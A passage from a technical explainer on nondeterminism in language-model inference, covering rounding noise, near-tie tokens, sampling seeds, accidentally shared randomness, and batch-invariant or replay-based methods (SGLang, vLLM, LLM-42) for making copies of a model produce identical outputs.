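The formula works well for averages over many prompts. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a fine-tuned version of the model answer 256 GSM8K questions in BF16, alone and in a batch of 32. The answers averaged 119 tokens, and 197 of roughly 30,000 tokens flipped, or 0.65%. At that rate, (1 − h)^T predicts that 54% of the answers diverge, and 53.8% did. They also trained a version with a penalty on small margins, which had 128 flips. The formula predicts that 39% of its answers diverge, and 38.1% did. The largest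 rounding changes were the same size in both versions, which is good evidence that the change in margins reduced the flips.

### Near ties cluster at particular tokens

Copies that must divide a task all have the same prompt, and a constant flip chance per token is a poor model for a single prompt. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The runs produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs shared the first 102 tokens. At token 103, after "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

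No constant flip chance fits these results. For the most common text to survive in only 78 of 1,000 runs, h would have to be about 0.26% per token. The first 102 tokens of the 1,000 runs would then contain about 260 flips, but they contain none. A better model gives each token its own flip chance hₜ, so that two runs agree after T tokens with probability

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T).

Most of the hₜ are practically zero, and a few near ties account for nearly all the divergence. Where these near ties fall depends on the prompt, so the length of an answer is only a rough guide to whether two copies will diverge. Two runs picked at random from the 1,000 had a 1.6% chance of splitting at token 103. The chance that they had split by token 1,000 was at least 92%, because no single text accounted for more than 7.8% of the runs.

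The number of distinct texts is also small for 1,000 runs, probably because batches of different sizes can share a reduction order. In the measurements by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave the same statistics. Some combinations of batch size and passage length removed the noise. With passages of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed more than half of the margins, while a batch of 32 changed none. With passages of 512 tokens, none of these three batch sizes changed any margins. In such a case, the copies produce the same text however small the margin is.

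How often rounding differences change the text also depends on the kind of task. LLM-42, a system built by Gond and colleagues, recomputes generated tokens in a fixed reduction order and goes back whenever it finds a mismatch. It went back 3,351 times on 4,096 requests based on scientific papers. On 4,096 requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, it went back 96 times, although the answers were about equally long on average. It never went back on one set of 4,096 artificial requests with 256-token answers.

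### After the first different token

Gond and colleagues also measured what follows a flip. They ran 350 ShareGPT requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then again on a server that received six requests per second. Every answer was 512 tokens long. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before they first diverged, and some matched to the end. For most requests, almost no tokens matched between the first divergence and the second.

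So once two texts split, they rarely match again when compared position by position. But if one text contains an extra word, every later word shifts by one place and counts as a mismatch, even if the rest of the answer is the same. The near-zero second stretch therefore does not show that the answers differ in meaning.

When copies divide work, their final decisions matter more than their wording. In Du and colleagues' comparison of BF16 and FP16, TinyLlama wrote identical texts in both formats for 41% of the GSM8K problems but reached the same final number for 58%. The gap was larger for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It wrote identical answers to only 26.2% of the tasks, but the two programs either both passed or both failed on 97.6%.

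The same Qwen model switched between right and wrong answers on 19 of 100 GSM8K problems when the format changed. Its overall score barely moved, from 27% to 28%, because the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was better at the task, solving 66% of the problems, and only 2% of its results changed. A plausible explanation is that a model reaches the same answer by several routes when a problem is easy for it, but not when it is close to guessing.

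### Short answers and long reasoning

According to Yuan and colleagues, *LLM Stability* (Berk Atil and colleagues, 2024) reported that variation between runs grows with the length of the output. Reasoning models are therefore the most susceptible, because they write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

Yuan and colleagues measured this with greedy decoding in the same twelve settings (two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32). They tested two reasoning models, limited to 32,768 output tokens, and two ordinary chat models, limited to 2,048. The table compares one Llama-family model of each kind on the 500 problems of the MATH500 benchmark. The spreads are standard deviations across the twelve settings.

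| Model | Format | Problems with differing texts | Mean divergence point | Spread of accuracy | Mean spread of answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | BF16 | 100% | token 77 | 1.6 points | 4,015 tokens |
| | FP16 | 87.8% | token 463 | 0.7 points | 2,518 tokens |
| | FP32 | 6.0% | token 1,855 | 0.2 points | 146 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (chat) | BF16 | 77.6% | token 38 | 0.9 points | 124 tokens |
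| | FP16 | 36.0% | token 285 | 0.3 points | 41 tokens |
| | FP32 | 9.2% | token 1,510 | 0.1 points | 3 tokens |

In BF16, the reasoning model diverged on more problems than the chat model, though no sooner, and its answers then varied far more in length. Accuracy varied most for another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the 30 competition problems of AIME'24. In BF16, its standard deviation was 9.15 percentage points for accuracy, or nearly three problems, and about 9,200 tokens for answer length. In FP32, it produced the same text for each problem across all twelve settings.

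These rates overstate how often two copies on the same service would diverge. A problem counts as divergent if any of the twelve texts differs from the others, and the divergence point is the first place where any of them differs. Two texts chosen from the twelve would match more often and for longer. The settings also vary the type and number of GPUs, which may be the same for all copies on one service.

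Length only partly explains why reasoning models diverge. Du and colleagues compared reasoning models with chat models of the same size and limited both to 256 tokens. The share of prompts that produced identical texts in BF16 and FP16 was 10 to 15 percentage points lower for the reasoning models. Near ties, defined as margins below 0.001, were 1.7 times as common in these models. A chain of reasoning contains many places where several next words would do equally well, for example where the model could either check a result or move on.

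Noise has few chances to change a short answer. If the prompt tells each copy to reply with only "A" or "B", the reply depends on the margin at a single token. Du and colleagues checked TinyLlama on 100 problems, and its first token was the same in BF16 and FP16 on all of them. The average margin was 0.70, while the typical change in a logit was 0.026. Some Qwen models' first tokens differed between the two formats on every prompt, but those models also produced invalid numbers in FP16, a fault that would not make copies running in the same format differ.

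The flips that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty recorded on GSM8K suggest how close two tokens must be in probability for noise to change which one is chosen. At half of the flips, the margin was 0.125 or less, which means at most 53% against 47% if only two tokens are possible. The largest margin at any flip, across four trained versions of their small model, was 0.875, or 71% against 29%. If a prompt makes job A 73% likely, as in the earlier example, the margin is 1, and batching noise would almost never make a copy take job B.

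Even when two tokens' logits tie exactly, numerical noise gives two copies different jobs less often than coin tosses would. About half of the changes in BF16 and FP16 are zero, and at a tie the software takes the token that comes first in the vocabulary. If the other half of the changes favour each token equally often, a copy whose logits tie exactly and a copy in a batch of another size take different jobs about a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for two coin tosses.

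If copies reason at length before choosing a job, their texts will usually differ by the time they choose, provided their batches differed along the way. Whether they choose different jobs depends on the prompt. If every line of reasoning favours job A, for example because the prompt lists it first, the copies will give different reasons but all choose A.

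## How sampling seeds separate copies or keep them together

Under greedy decoding, copies can differ only if something changes their logits. Many services instead sample each token, so copies with bitwise identical logits can still write different texts, but only if they get different random numbers. Whether they do depends on how the server seeds its random number generator.

### Two ways to draw a token

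Suppose a prompt asks each copy to reply with one of three jobs, A, B or C, and the model gives these jobs probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at T = 1. In the dart method described earlier, A's piece of the line runs from 0 to 0.5, B's from 0.5 to 0.8, and C's from 0.8 to 1. A draw of 0.42 picks A, and a draw of 0.63 picks B.

Most modern inference engines use another method, *Gumbel-max sampling*, because it runs faster on GPUs, according to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*. The server takes a separate random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for every token and converts it into noise, gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ). It then picks the token with the highest value of

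zᵢ + T·gᵢ,

where zᵢ is the token's logit. At temperature 0 the noise disappears and the method becomes greedy decoding.

The table shows two example draws. The random numbers for A, B and C are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30 in the first draw, and 0.20, 0.85 and 0.55 in the second.

| Job | Logit | Noise, first draw | Sum, first draw | Noise, second draw | Sum, second draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.31 | 0.67 | **1.98** | −0.48 | 0.83 |
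| B | 0.80 | 0.37 | 1.17 | 1.82 | **2.62** |
| C | 0.39 | −0.19 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

The first draw picks A and the second picks B. Over many draws, the three jobs are picked 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) uses an equivalent form of the method that makes the reason easier to see. At T = 1, the token with the highest sum also has the lowest value of −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ. This value behaves like token i's finishing time in a race where its speed is pᵢ. Each token's chance of finishing first is its share of the total speed, which is pᵢ because the probabilities add up to 1.

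The server may discard unlikely tokens before the draw. A *top-k* filter keeps the k tokens with the highest logits, and a *top-p* filter keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. With top-p set to 0.4, only A would remain in this example, so every copy would choose A regardless of its random numbers.

### Separate seeds and common seeds

If one copy makes the first draw in the table and another makes the second, they take jobs A and B. Copies with independent seeds make separate draws like these at every token, so they have private randomness. Two such copies both pick A with probability 0.5², both pick B with 0.3², and both pick C with 0.2². These probabilities add up to 38%, so the copies take different jobs 62% of the time.

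Two copies with the same seed make different draws if one copy's generator has already used some of its numbers for other requests. The seed fixes the generator's whole list of numbers, but the generator also has a *state*, which records how far along the list it is.

Copies with the same seed, state and request have shared randomness. Unless rounding differs, they pick the same token at every step and write the same text. A higher temperature doesn't separate them, because it makes B and C more likely for both copies and both still make the same draw.

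### What rounding does to a common draw

Rounding can separate two copies that make the same draws, because it gives them slightly different probabilities. Suppose one copy has 50%, 30% and 20% for the three jobs and the other has 49%, 30% and 21%. Most rounding changes are smaller than this, but the numbers are easy to follow. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is

D = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

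or the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is 1%.

The copies must pick different tokens at least 1% of the time, however the server samples. The first copy picks A 50% of the time and the second picks it 49% of the time, so both can pick A at most 49% of the time. The same limit is 30% for B and 20% for C. These limits add up to 99%, which is 1 − D, so the copies' chance of picking different tokens is at least D.

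Neither common method reaches this minimum in the example. With the dart method, the boundaries between jobs lie at 0.50 and 0.80 for one copy and at 0.49 and 0.79 for the other. A dart that lands between 0.49 and 0.50, or between 0.79 and 0.80, gives the copies different jobs, so they differ 2% of the time. For Gumbel sampling, Daliri and colleagues derive the exact chance of agreement:

P(same token) = Σⱼ 1 / Σᵢ max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ).

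This gives 98.7%, so the copies differ 1.3% of the time. Daliri and colleagues also prove that the chance of different tokens under Gumbel sampling is at most 2D/(1 + D), which is less than twice the minimum. The dart method has no such guarantee. If 1% of the probability moves from the first token on the line to the last, every boundary in between shifts, and each shift adds to the chance of a mismatch.

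In general, copies can't reach the minimum because neither knows the other's probabilities. Daliri and colleagues show this with three parties that use the same random numbers. One chooses between A and B with equal probability, the second between A and C, and the third between B and C. No option is open to all three, so at most one pair can agree on any draw. At least one pair therefore agrees no more than a third of the time, even though D is ½ for each pair, so the bound would allow them to agree half the time.

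With only two options, both methods reach the minimum exactly, so the effect of rounding is simple to estimate. If the likelier token has probability p at T = 1 and rounding changes the gap between the two logits by d, then p changes by about p(1 − p)·d, and D equals the size of that change. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured batching noise with a standard deviation of 0.0105 in FP16 and about eight times that in BF16. In the earlier choice between two jobs at 73% and 27%, noise of that size would make copies that share a draw differ about 0.2% of the time in FP16 and 1.7% in BF16.

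When the top two logits are far apart, numerical noise almost never changes which token greedy decoding picks. It occasionally can with sampling that adds a seeded random value to each logit and picks the token with the largest sum, because the random values sometimes make the top two sums almost equal. Copies that share a seed can therefore diverge even at tokens where the top logits are far apart.

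Karvonen and colleagues measured how often copies with the same seed agree. They developed a way for customers to check that a company runs the model it advertises. The checker feeds the company's text through a trusted copy of the model, regenerates the random numbers from the seed, and works out which token the trusted copy would have picked at each position. The checker's arithmetic differs from the company's because the company generates the text token by token, while the checker processes it all at once. More than 98% of tokens matched. At the remaining positions, usually only two or three tokens were possible.

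That agreement is high for single tokens but not enough to keep long texts identical. If exactly 98% of tokens matched and mismatches were spread evenly, half of all pairs of copies would have split after about 35 tokens. Shared random numbers still have some effect after the split, as they do even between different models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compared models using the same source of randomness and reached the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples than with separate random numbers.

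### How servers choose the seed

An operator can set one random seed for a whole inference engine or a separate seed for each request. With a single seed, all requests draw random numbers from the same sequence, so the numbers a request gets depend on what the engine has processed before. With a seed for each request, those numbers don't depend on other traffic.

According to *Reproducibility*, from the documentation of the widely used engine vLLM, the seed in the current version, V1, is 0 unless the operator chooses another, and results stay consistent from one run to the next even at temperatures above 0. The older version, V0, had no default seed, so runs were not reproducible. Operators can't switch the seed off in V1 because an engine's worker processes sometimes have to sample the same tokens as each other, as in *speculative decoding*, where a small model drafts several tokens and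 the large model checks them together.

A fixed default seed can make separate servers produce the same text. If a script starts ten fresh vLLM engines and sends each one the same prompt as its first request, all ten random number generators start from seed 0. The copies then make the same draws and write the same text unless rounding differences separate them. This would be less likely on servers that have been running for a while, because each has handled different traffic and its generator has reached a different state. Ten copies on a single engine also get different draws, because they use different numbers from its generator's sequence. But if the operator restarts the engine and sends the same ten requests in the same way, the engine produces the same ten sets of draws again.

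LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (September 2025) announced a stricter setting for SGLang, called deterministic mode, along with per-request seeds. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, a request's seed normally takes effect even outside that mode. In deterministic mode, the engine uses a sampling seed of 42 by default. Ten copies with the same prompt and no seeds of their own should then write the same text, even on a single server and at a high temperature. The mode also fixes the reduction order, so rounding can't separate them either. The remedy in SGLang's documentation is to send a different seed with each request. Developers who train models by reinforcement learning need this because they want many different answers to one prompt and need to be able to reproduce each one.

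OpenAI introduced a seed for its commercial service in November 2023. Developers who sent the same seed and settings each time would get "(mostly) consistent outputs", according to OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023). Each response also included a *system fingerprint*, a code for the combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration that produced it. OpenAI expected the fingerprint to change a few times a year, and outputs could then differ even with the same seed and settings.

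Even OpenAI's own demonstration was not fully repeatable. Five requests for a short news item about Mars, all with seed 123 and temperature 0, produced four different texts, although all five responses had the same fingerprint. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers the same feature on Microsoft's cloud service, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the fingerprint match.

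In 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* marks both fields as deprecated, so developers should stop relying on them, and recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reported finding no way to set a seed in Responses. Without a seed setting, developers can't give their copies the same seed by mistake, but they also can't check that the seeds differ.

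### Random numbers that programs shared by accident

Programmers have often given several processes the same random numbers without noticing. One well-known case involved PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, which uses several *worker* processes to load training data. Many programmers had these workers randomly change each example using NumPy, a library for numerical computing. On Linux, new workers normally start as copies of the main process and inherit everything in its memory, including the state of NumPy's random number generator.

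In the PyTorch forum post *DataLoader workers generate the same random augmentations*, every worker made the same sequence of random changes (6, then 8, then 7, then 6). The main process had not used its own generator between passes through the data, so the new workers inherited the same state as the old ones and repeated the sequence. Pärnamaa called the problem "a bug that plagues thousands of open-source ML projects" in a 2021 blog post.

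The user's workaround seeded each worker with the time and its process number. PyTorch later solved the problem for all users by combining a shared base seed with each worker's number, as PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data._utils.worker* shows. It adds the two numbers to seed its own generator and Python's, but scrambles them before seeding NumPy's. PyTorch's *Add generate_state for NumPy seeding* explains that Python and NumPy use the same algorithm, so equal seeds would have given both libraries the same random numbers. The workers still share the base seed, but their different worker numbers are enough to give them different draws.

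The other case is virtual machines, simulated computers that run on a physical one. An operator can save a *snapshot* of a virtual machine, including its memory and the state of any random number generator, and restart the machine from it repeatedly. Ristenpart and Yilek (2010), in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, tested whether restored machines repeat the secret numbers that protect web traffic.

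They opened a browser in a virtual machine, took a snapshot, restored it twice, and visited a different website each time. Firefox sent both sites the same secret in every trial. If the user moved the mouse by 100 pixels before the visit, the secrets differed, because Firefox refreshed its random number generator after every 100 mouse events.

The web server Apache added new information to its random number generator before it handled a request, but by default this was only the time in seconds, a process number and some memory contents, all of which could be the same after two restarts. When Ristenpart and Yilek compared pairs of restarts from one snapshot, the server reused the random number behind its digital signature in all 20 pairs with VirtualBox and in 10 of 40 with VMware. An attacker who has two signatures made with the same number can compute the server's secret key.

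Reused random numbers can look perfectly random to an outsider. Ristenpart and Yilek distinguish *reused* randomness, which is uniform and private but may have appeared before, from randomness that an attacker can predict. For copies that need to take different roles, reused randomness is no better than a common seed. If the agents' computers had all started from the same snapshot, drawing a random number from its own computer would not help an agent take a different role.

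Ristenpart and Yilek recommend giving the generator fresh randomness after every restore, ideally from hardware outside the virtual machine. The operating system's own generator is not a safe source by itself. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) found cases where Linux produced the same bits each time it resumed from a snapshot, and proposed a replacement. Since 2022, Linux has reseeded its generator when the software hosting a virtual machine signals that it has restored or cloned the machine.

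Ristenpart and Yilek also added a second defence to OpenSSL, the library that Apache uses for encryption. Their version scrambles each random number together with the data it is meant to protect, so two different messages get different numbers even if the generator repeats. This would not separate identical copies, because the same random number and the same data give the same result.

### How much more sampling does than rounding

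For a single choice between two tokens, sampling with different seeds makes copies differ far more often than rounding does. At T = 1, copies with separate draws differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If they share a draw, rounding makes them differ with probability about p(1 − p)·d. Separate draws are therefore about 2/d times as likely to make the copies differ, whatever the value of p. With the batching noise that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured, this ratio is about 190 in FP16 and 24 in BF16.

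The difference is smaller for whole texts, because rounding gets a chance to change every token. In October 2026 the German consultancy trendig sent one question to OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini 100 times under each of six settings. The question asked for three reasons, in one sentence each, why an unreliable software test might pass on a second try. trendig's *LLM-Testing* reports how many different answers came back:

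| Temperature | No seed | Seed 42 every time | A new seed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 30 | 27 |
| 1 | 100 | 26 | 100 |

At temperature 1, using the same seed cut the number of different answers from 100 to 26, so the seed field still worked even though it was deprecated. The remaining variation was about the same as at temperature 0, where the seed has no effect. According to trendig, the model's probabilities probably changed from call to call, which rounding would cause, but an outside user can't confirm this.

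With a shared seed, the most common answer appeared 13 times, so at least 88% of pairs of answers still differed. With new seeds, all pairs differed. So copies that write at length still produce many different texts when they share a seed, at least on this service and for this one prompt. But copies that reply with a single word will nearly always choose the same job if an operator gives them all seed 42 to make a test repeatable.

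## How engineers make inference deterministic

Copies with the same seed draw the same random numbers, so only rounding can make their outputs differ. Engineers have found several ways to prevent that too, for reasons unrelated to teams of copies. A developer who tests software built on a model needs to know whether a new answer comes from a change in the program or in the batch. Gond and colleagues point out that some bugs in inference engines appear only in particular batches, and these bugs are hard to find if the output varies anyway. In finance, health care and law, auditors may need to replay a model's exact response. Researchers want others to reproduce their benchmark scores, but Yuan and colleagues saw scores change by several points when only the hardware and the batch size changed.

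Reinforcement learning has the strictest requirements for determinism. The model writes many answers, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A fast inference engine usually generates the answers, and the trainer recomputes the probability of every token with its own software. Both run the same model, but Xin and colleagues found that the two probabilities matched bit for bit for only 1.0 to 47.7% of tokens. The model is therefore trained, in effect, on answers from a slightly different model, which researchers call *off-policy* training.

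Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems in three ways to see how much the mismatch between the engine's and the trainer's probabilities matters. With no correction for the mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through training, at about the point where the two probabilities suddenly diverged. Training went smoothly with a standard correction, which reweights the answers according to how far the two probabilities differ. It also went smoothly without any correction when the engine and the trainer computed identical bits. Each setup was run only once, but Xin and colleagues saw the same contrast with a different training recipe.

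### Three guarantees

The word *deterministic* can refer to three guarantees, which differ in what may change without affecting the text.

| Guarantee | What it requires | What can still separate copies with equal prompts and random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Same machine, same batch | Kernels without atomic adds | Other requests in the batch, cached prefixes, different hardware |
| Any batch | Batch-invariant kernels, or a replay in a fixed shape | Different GPU models, GPU counts or software versions |
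| Any hardware | One order of addition and one set of rounding rules on every GPU | Nothing in the arithmetic |

Ordinary inference already mostly meets the same-machine guarantee. That guarantee is little help to someone who shares a server with other users, because the other requests in the batch keep changing. Most engineering work has gone into the any-batch guarantee.

### Batch-invariant kernels

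Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention so that batch size no longer affects the reduction order.

Normalization is the easiest operation to make deterministic. The kernel assigns each token's vector to one processor, which does the whole sum. If the batch grows, each processor handles more vectors in turn, and the order of addition within each vector stays the same. If the batch shrinks, the spare processors stay idle, whereas an ordinary kernel would split each vector across several processors. Small batches finish quickly, so the idle processors add little delay. On larger batches, Gond and colleagues found the kernel up to 50% slower than the standard one.

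To make matrix multiplication batch-invariant, engineers use one tile size and one tensor-core instruction for every batch, and they don't split the sums (a technique called split-K). This wastes computation when the batch is small. An instruction built for 256 rows does eight times as much arithmetic as a batch of 32 needs. An ordinary library would switch to a smaller instruction, which may add the numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab's kernel ran about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. Gond and colleagues measured a much larger loss for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where NVIDIA's library peaked at 527 trillion operations per second and the batch-invariant kernel at 194. They attribute the gap to the lack of split-K and to newer hardware features that the batch-invariant kernel does not use.

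Attention is harder because a server can process the same text in different portions. Say a kernel reads keys in blocks of 32, and a request has 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones. A kernel that handles the cached and new tokens separately needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If nothing is cached, the same 128 tokens fill four blocks, so the kernel groups the additions differently. Thinking Machines Lab therefore writes the new keys and values into the cache, then runs attention over the whole cache.

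The other difficulty is split-KV, the division of a long cache among processors. Engineers can't just drop it, because one request with a very long cache could then hold up the server while most of the GPU sits idle. An ordinary kernel cuts the cache into as many equal pieces as it needs to keep the GPU busy. Always using four pieces would remove the effect of the load, but where the cuts fall would still depend on the amount of text in the pass.

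If the server generates the 900th token of a text in decode, the cache holds 900 tokens, and splitting it into four gives pieces of 225. If the server processes the same token as part of a 1,000-token prefill, each piece has 250, so the token's sum is grouped differently. The batch-invariant kernel instead fixes the size of the pieces, for example at 256. The sum for the 900th token then always consists of three pieces of 256 and one of 132. A 1,000-token cache gives three pieces of 256 and one of 232. Longer texts have more pieces, but the existing cuts stay in the same places.

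These kernels made all 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt identical. To measure how much they slow inference, Thinking Machines Lab timed a single GPU on 1,000 requests of about 100 output tokens each. The standard vLLM engine took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, about 62% longer than the standard engine.

### Adoption in SGLang and vLLM

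SGLang had a deterministic mode within two weeks. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34.35% with two of the mode's attention kernels. In one test, LMSYS cut prompts of different lengths from a single long text and mixed them at random in batches. Over 50 trials, the normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs for one prompt length, while the deterministic mode always produced one.

The scheduler also affected the sums, so new kernels alone were not enough. SGLang uses *chunked prefill*, which splits long prompts so that no pass gets too large. With a limit of 8,192 tokens per pass and two prompts of 6,000 tokens, the scheduler would take all of the first and 2,192 tokens of the second. If attention works in pieces of 2,048 tokens, that cut falls 144 tokens into a piece, and its position depends on the length of the first prompt. In deterministic mode, the scheduler cuts only at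 multiples of 2,048 tokens.

The first release of SGLang's deterministic mode did not support mixtures of experts, and it was deterministic on one or two GPUs but not on more. Two GPUs give deterministic results because each sum between them has only two terms, and a + b equals b + a even in floating point. With four terms, the result can depend on how they are grouped. SGLang's current documentation includes an example with a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and lists options for NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Huawei chips. FlashInfer, one of the three most common attention kernels, still doesn't support prefix caching in this mode.

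vLLM has a similar mode, still in beta, which an operator switches on with one environment variable. An earlier version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* required an NVIDIA GPU of the H100 generation or later. The current vLLM page extends this to the A100 generation, to AMD's Instinct GPUs and to Intel's, and vLLM has a separate version for Huawei's Ascend processors. The list of tested models includes DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Llama 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and several sizes of Qwen3. When a model runs on several GPUs, the mode adds their partial sums in a fixed order.

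Deterministic modes can slow inference far more than the early figures suggest. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues measured the time per output token for two models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, each on four H100s. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long as its standard mode, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. Both deterministic modes use a single conservative kernel for each operation.

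Detent, a system built by Xin and colleagues, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard engines. Many fast kernels are batch-invariant once their settings are fixed, so Detent focuses on the code that chooses those settings. It represents this code as a graph and looks for the smallest set of values that blocks every path from the batch to the choice of kernel. For FlashAttention-3, three values are enough. Detent then tries permitted settings on a sample of the expected traffic and keeps the fastest combination for as long as the server runs.

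Zhao and colleagues solve the problem with padding. If the server pads every batch to the same shape, position-invariant kernels give repeatable results and can keep their speed. Engineers still have to switch off or replace the exceptions, such as split-KV in decode.

An inference mode labeled "deterministic" may still produce varying results. *Vosti* (2026) reports that both vLLM's and SGLang's modes produced some mismatched logits in tests that varied the batch size, how the server split a prompt for processing, and the reuse of cached prefixes. A mismatch changes the text only when candidate tokens are nearly tied, so two copies on such a server would agree far more often than on an ordinary one, but agreement isn't guaranteed. The same paper notes that DeepSeek-V4's developers built batch-invariant kernels into the model's training software.

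### Replaying tokens in a fixed shape

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, including those that don't need determinism. Gond and colleagues show this with a server that generates 845 tokens per second for 10 requests and 931 for 11. If the eleventh request needs a deterministic answer, SGLang has to run the whole batch on the slower kernels, and the rate falls to about 415 tokens per second, a drop they put at 56%. With their own system, LLM-42, published in January 2026, the rate is 911.

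LLM-42 lets the server generate tokens the fast way and check them afterwards. The Feynman prompt can illustrate the steps if we count each word as one token.

1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with other prompts, so the first token of the answer is always the same.
2. It generates the next few tokens with ordinary kernels, in whatever batch is present. Suppose the text has reached "1918," and the fast path adds "in", "New" and "York".
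3. It replays these tokens together in a single pass. The pass always has the same shape, so the reduction order is fixed. For every position, the replay gives the token that should come next.
4. If the replay agrees with all three tokens, the server commits them. It also keeps the token that the replay predicts after "York", so it gains one.
5. If the replay agrees with "in" but follows it with "Queens", the server commits "in" and "Queens", discards "New" and "York", and resumes fast generation from there. This is a *rollback*.

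In either case, the keys and values from the replay replace those in the cache. Otherwise, rounding differences in the cache could affect later tokens even though the committed tokens were correct. The user sees only committed tokens. Each replay yields at least one, so generation always moves forward.

The method is efficient because a replay handles many tokens in parallel and flips are rare. More than half of the requests needed no rollback. Small replays use the GPU poorly and take up to 0.75 milliseconds per token, compared with 0.05 for a replay of 512 tokens. But longer replays can waste more tokens, because the server must discard everything after a flip. The server generated 6.81% extra tokens with replays of 32 tokens and 46.41% with replays of 256. LLM-42 therefore combines short stretches from several requests in one replay, for example 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

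Each request can opt in to this treatment, which is off by default. In the prototype, a replay briefly pauses every request on the server, and requests can't share cached prefixes. A later system, MarginGate, replays only the steps with a small margin between the top two tokens. According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, it made the texts from Llama-3.1-8B repeatable by checking 18.56% of the steps.

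### Less noise or wider margins

Engineers can also reduce the numerical noise or the number of near ties without fixing the reduction order, but this only makes flips rarer.

Running everything in FP32 almost eliminates the noise, but it takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before multiplying with it, so all the arithmetic has FP32 precision. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of problems gave differing texts across batch sizes and GPU configurations, compared with more than 90% for one reasoning model in BF16.

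Higher precision alone makes flips rarer, but only bitwise-identical results eliminate them. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports the margin between the top two candidate tokens at 2.6 million generated tokens. For margins below 0.1, the share of tokens within a given distance of a tie was nearly proportional to that distance, so the flip rate falls roughly in proportion to the noise.

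In November 2026 Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to widen the margins instead. They fine-tuned a model with the loss

L = L_CE + λ · max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂)).

L_CE is the usual training loss, which falls as the model gives the correct next token a higher probability, and λ sets the weight of the added penalty. The penalty applies only where the gap between the two highest logits, z₁ and z₂, is smaller than a target m. The researchers set m to twice a value close to the largest rounding change they had measured, reasoning that rounding could lower the highest logit and raise the second-highest at the same time. But they had measured changes in the gap, which already include both effects, so the doubling is more cautious than their argument requires. The doubled value still gave the best trade-off in their tests.

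The penalty applies to the two tokens the model ranks highest, whether or not either is correct. An earlier version compared the correct token with the highest-ranked other token. When the correct token ranked third or seventh, training pushed it up towards the top token and created new near ties, and the median margin fell from 1.125 to 0.625.

The final version is the penalty that made answers diverge less often in the GSM8K test described earlier. It adds no computation when the model runs, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining flips happened at the same typical margin as before, because the penalty makes small margins less common but doesn't eliminate them, and the hardware's noise is unchanged. Training with the penalty on mathematics did not make answers to programming problems more repeatable. All the training used models with about half a billion parameters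 or fewer, so the effect on larger models is unknown.

In one comparison, fine-tuning without the penalty still reduced flips by 22%, because it made the model more confident about the kind of text it was trained on. If that holds for larger models, training copies well for their task may be enough to remove some of their accidental differences.

### Agreement across GPU models and GPU counts

Batch-invariant kernels do not make different types of GPU produce the same text. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* compares three NVIDIA GPUs (the A100, L40S and H100) on twelve combinations of language model and benchmark. With greedy decoding in BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems gave different texts on at least two GPUs. When only the makeup of the batches varied, repeated runs on the same GPU differed in at most about 25% of comparisons.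 LayerCast reduced the differences between GPUs to 0.51% or less, and to zero in seven of the twelve combinations.

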